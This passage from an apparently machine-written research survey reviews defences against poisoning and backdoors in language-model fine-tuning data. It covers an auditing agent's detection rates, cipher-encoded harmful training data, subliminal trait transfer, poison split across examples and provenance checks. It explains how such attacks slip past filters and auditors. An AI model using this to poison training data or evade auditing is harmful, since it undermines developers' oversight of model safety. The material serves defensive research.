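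Researchers also need to know how often such tests wrongly flag clean models. To help measure this, *ToxScreen* (2026) pairs each poisoned model with a control trained on the same data without the poison. Most of its poisoned models had 10% poison in their training data, and the others had 1% or 5%. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) covers poison that affects only one type of task, such as summarizing, when the clean training data contains no examples of that task. An auditor has to find the affected task before measuring what is wrong with the model's behavior on it.

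The most detailed test of inspecting the whole is *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025). Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. A customer can misuse this service to remove the model's safeguards, even with data that contains no single example a content filter would reject. The researchers gave an AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, access to the data and to the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent investigated and then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

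In one attack, the harmful examples were written in a cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from the data and used it to put a harmful question to the original and fine-tuned models. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer in the same cipher. The agent needed the data to learn the cipher and the model to see how it would respond.

The agent audited models from eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, 20 times each. The table shows the share of attack audits that the agent scored above the threshold.

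| What the agent could use | Detected, at a 1% false positive rate | Detected, at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A fixed set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The data and questions to both models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The data, questions and the fixed set of harmful requests | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| The data, questions and summaries of the whole dataset | 43.7% | 51.1% |
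| The data, questions, and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, with summaries of the whole dataset | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, with the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Questioning the models did not improve on reading the data alone. The agent did better when it also had summaries of the whole dataset or a set of harmful requests, either fixed or adapted to the attack. The first column is fragile, as the drop to 4.2% shows, while the second is steadier. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm, and a few high scores can move the threshold a long way.

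Some of the high scores for harmless jobs were justified. One job trained the model on Kashmiri, a language with little available text, and the resulting model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. Repeating the audit also improved detection. When a second agent reviewed ten audits that had used only the data and questions, it detected 49.4% of the attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

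Egler and colleagues expected their agent to miss some backdoors that use clean labels or triggers based on meaning, and decomposed reasoning poison uses both. They also asked the agent to look for harmful behaviour, which does not include answering the wrong mathematics problem. A newer model would probably be a better auditor than Claude Sonnet 4, but nobody appears to have published a test of this.

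An auditor with access to Foerster and colleagues' data might still detect the attack. In the run with the most product poison, the trained model hopped on at least 70% of the questions for each link. An auditor who asked the model a few of the training questions with new numbers would probably see a hop, as long as they read the reasoning as well as the answer. This would work less well against Chaudhari and colleagues' attack, in which chemistry examples changed the model's advice about online privacy, because the auditor would first have to notice the planted passage and then guess which subject it affected.

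The next table shows how far the tests of these defences were from split reasoning poison.

| Defence | What it uses | Tested on poisoned reasoning? | Tested on poison split across examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSentry (Zhao and colleagues) | Each example's effect on the model | No | No, only on a trigger split within a prompt |
| Tracing poison through training errors (*Two Sides of the Same Coin*) | A model trained on the whole dataset | No | No |
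| Defensive poisoning (Kim and Lee) | Added triggers and further training | No | No |
| Fine-tuning on suspicious reasoning (Truong and Le) | The model's own reasoning | Yes, with an added trigger | No |
| Auditing agent (Egler and colleagues) | The data and both models | No | No, but each example looked harmless alone |
| Tests of the trained model (*ToxScreen*, *Localize-and-Detect*) | The trained model | No | No |

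### Traits that leave no visible sign

The auditing agent did worst on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their experiment. Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to have a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. The student came to prefer owls, although nothing in the numbers referred to them. The effect also appeared when they filtered the data and when the trait was a general tendency towards harmful behaviour.

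Cloud and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small training step on any text the teacher writes, whatever its subject, moves the student towards the teacher, provided both started from the same parameters. When the auditing agent did catch this attack, it was often because it mistook the instruction to write only numbers for an attempt to get around the model's safeguards.

Subliminal data looks innocent, but unlike the matching coins, its single examples must differ at least faintly from ordinary output. The teacher writes each example independently, so if each had exactly the same distribution as an ordinary model's output, the student could learn nothing more than it would from ordinary output. A defender can add up these faint differences across many examples. Draganov and colleagues' classifier, which was built to identify a writing model's favourite subject, did only slightly better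 than chance on a single answer. At the same rate, it would be right about 300 times in 1,000 answers from one model, compared with about 200 by chance. If the guesses were independent and had no bias of their own, that difference would be unmistakable. But the classifier could only recognize subjects it had been trained on.

Later work has both extended the original result and questioned it:

- *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that ordinary sentences can also carry a trait. Students trained on a teacher's accurate paraphrases became more likely to choose the teacher's favourite animal. For dolphins, the increase was 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with the animal and 18.1 when it contradicted the preference.
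- *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) covers 30 favourite colours. Students often picked up a colour related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own, so a test for one expected trait could miss the real change.
- In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained on its own writing, and a model with a hidden preference only scored it. The preference could still reach the student. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on another model, and results varied between traits and students.
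- *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common way of training a small adapter instead of the full model. Its experiments use models with public parameters, because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes the models in which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably.

Egan and colleagues also cite two studies in which the trait disappeared when the student's instructions differed between training and testing. Subliminal learning therefore seems to be real but depends heavily on the conditions. It is still a good test for detectors because a reader has so little evidence to work from.

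Egan and colleagues built a detector that does not need to know the trait. It requires several datasets on different tasks, all written by the same teacher. The defender fine-tunes a separate copy of one model on each dataset and records how the parameters change. Every dataset should push the model towards the trait by about the same amount, while the skills needed for the tasks vary. Suppose that four datasets produce these changes, in invented units:

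| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 200 |
| A skill | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 7.5 | 0.53 |

In any one dataset the skill is likely to hide the trait, and averaging the four does not help, since the skill's mean is four times larger. Dividing each mean by its variance reverses the order. With many parameters, the equivalent step is to multiply the average change Δ̄ by the inverse of the matrix S, which records how the changes vary across datasets:

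û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

The result, û, is a direction in the model's parameter space. When Egan and colleagues moved a model's parameters far in this direction, the model began to mention the hidden favourite animal in answers about other things. Removing the component along û from the training update suppressed the preference with almost no loss of ability on the tasks.

This clearly shows that comparing parts can reveal something that is very hard to see in any one of them, although the parts here are whole datasets. Someone who downloads a single poisoned dataset has nothing to compare it with. The method also returns a direction even when there is no trait, so a person still has to interpret it. The trait must be consistent across the datasets and unrelated to the skills. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences, in a 7-billion-parameter model.

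### Checking where the data came from

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where data comes from and testing the model that wrote it, which may reveal more when the data's content reveals little. For example, a model's preference for dolphins may be invisible in its paraphrases but obvious when someone asks it about animals.

Checking where data came from could also help detect poisoned reasoning data. The s1 dataset is public, and both Foerster and colleagues and Chaudhari and colleagues made their poisoned data from it. If an attacker offered either version as a copy of s1, comparing it with the original would expose the added or altered examples without anyone having to judge the reasoning. The same kind of comparison could have exposed the xz backdoor.

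The comparison is useless if the attacker publishes the data as a new collection, because there is no trusted original. A record of origins can show who made a dataset and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether its author was honest. The other suggestion, testing the model that wrote the data, would not help if a person altered the traces afterwards. No published study appears to have measured how well either check works against poisoned reasoning.

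### A dataset has no list of permitted combinations

Control-flow integrity can check a whole program because a compiler can work out from the source code which control transfers are permitted. Nobody writes an equivalent description of which examples may appear together in a dataset or what a model may conclude from them. Foerster and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three pieces of security advice: choose a strong password you can remember, keep important notes where you can find them, and email yourself critical information as a backup. Someone who follows all three might email themselves the one password they use everywhere. Yet a well-meaning guide could contain the same advice, and there is no rule for which tips must not appear together.

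A rule against switching problems within a trace would not work either. Some of the problems in Foerster and colleagues' sets are sensible steps towards solving others, and good reasoning often switches from a hard question to an easier one and then back. The rule would have to permit useful switches and forbid misleading ones, and telling them apart requires understanding the subject.

The purpose of the data also matters. Two of the jobs that Egler and colleagues audited trained a model to write insecure code. They counted one as an attack because the resulting model behaved badly in general. The other presented the code as educational and did not have that effect, so they counted it as harmless. They acknowledge that someone could still use the second model to obtain code for attacks, so the distinction is not entirely clean.

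For some subjects, such as mathematics, a defender could write part of the missing description. Equivalent problems must have the same answer for every input, so a program could test each claimed equivalence on small numbers. It would find that the product of the whole numbers and the product of the Fibonacci numbers differ at x = 2. This check would need only one training example at a time, and it should catch the published product poison without flagging ordinary arithmetic mistakes. A program could not check advice about passwords or immigration by such a calculation.
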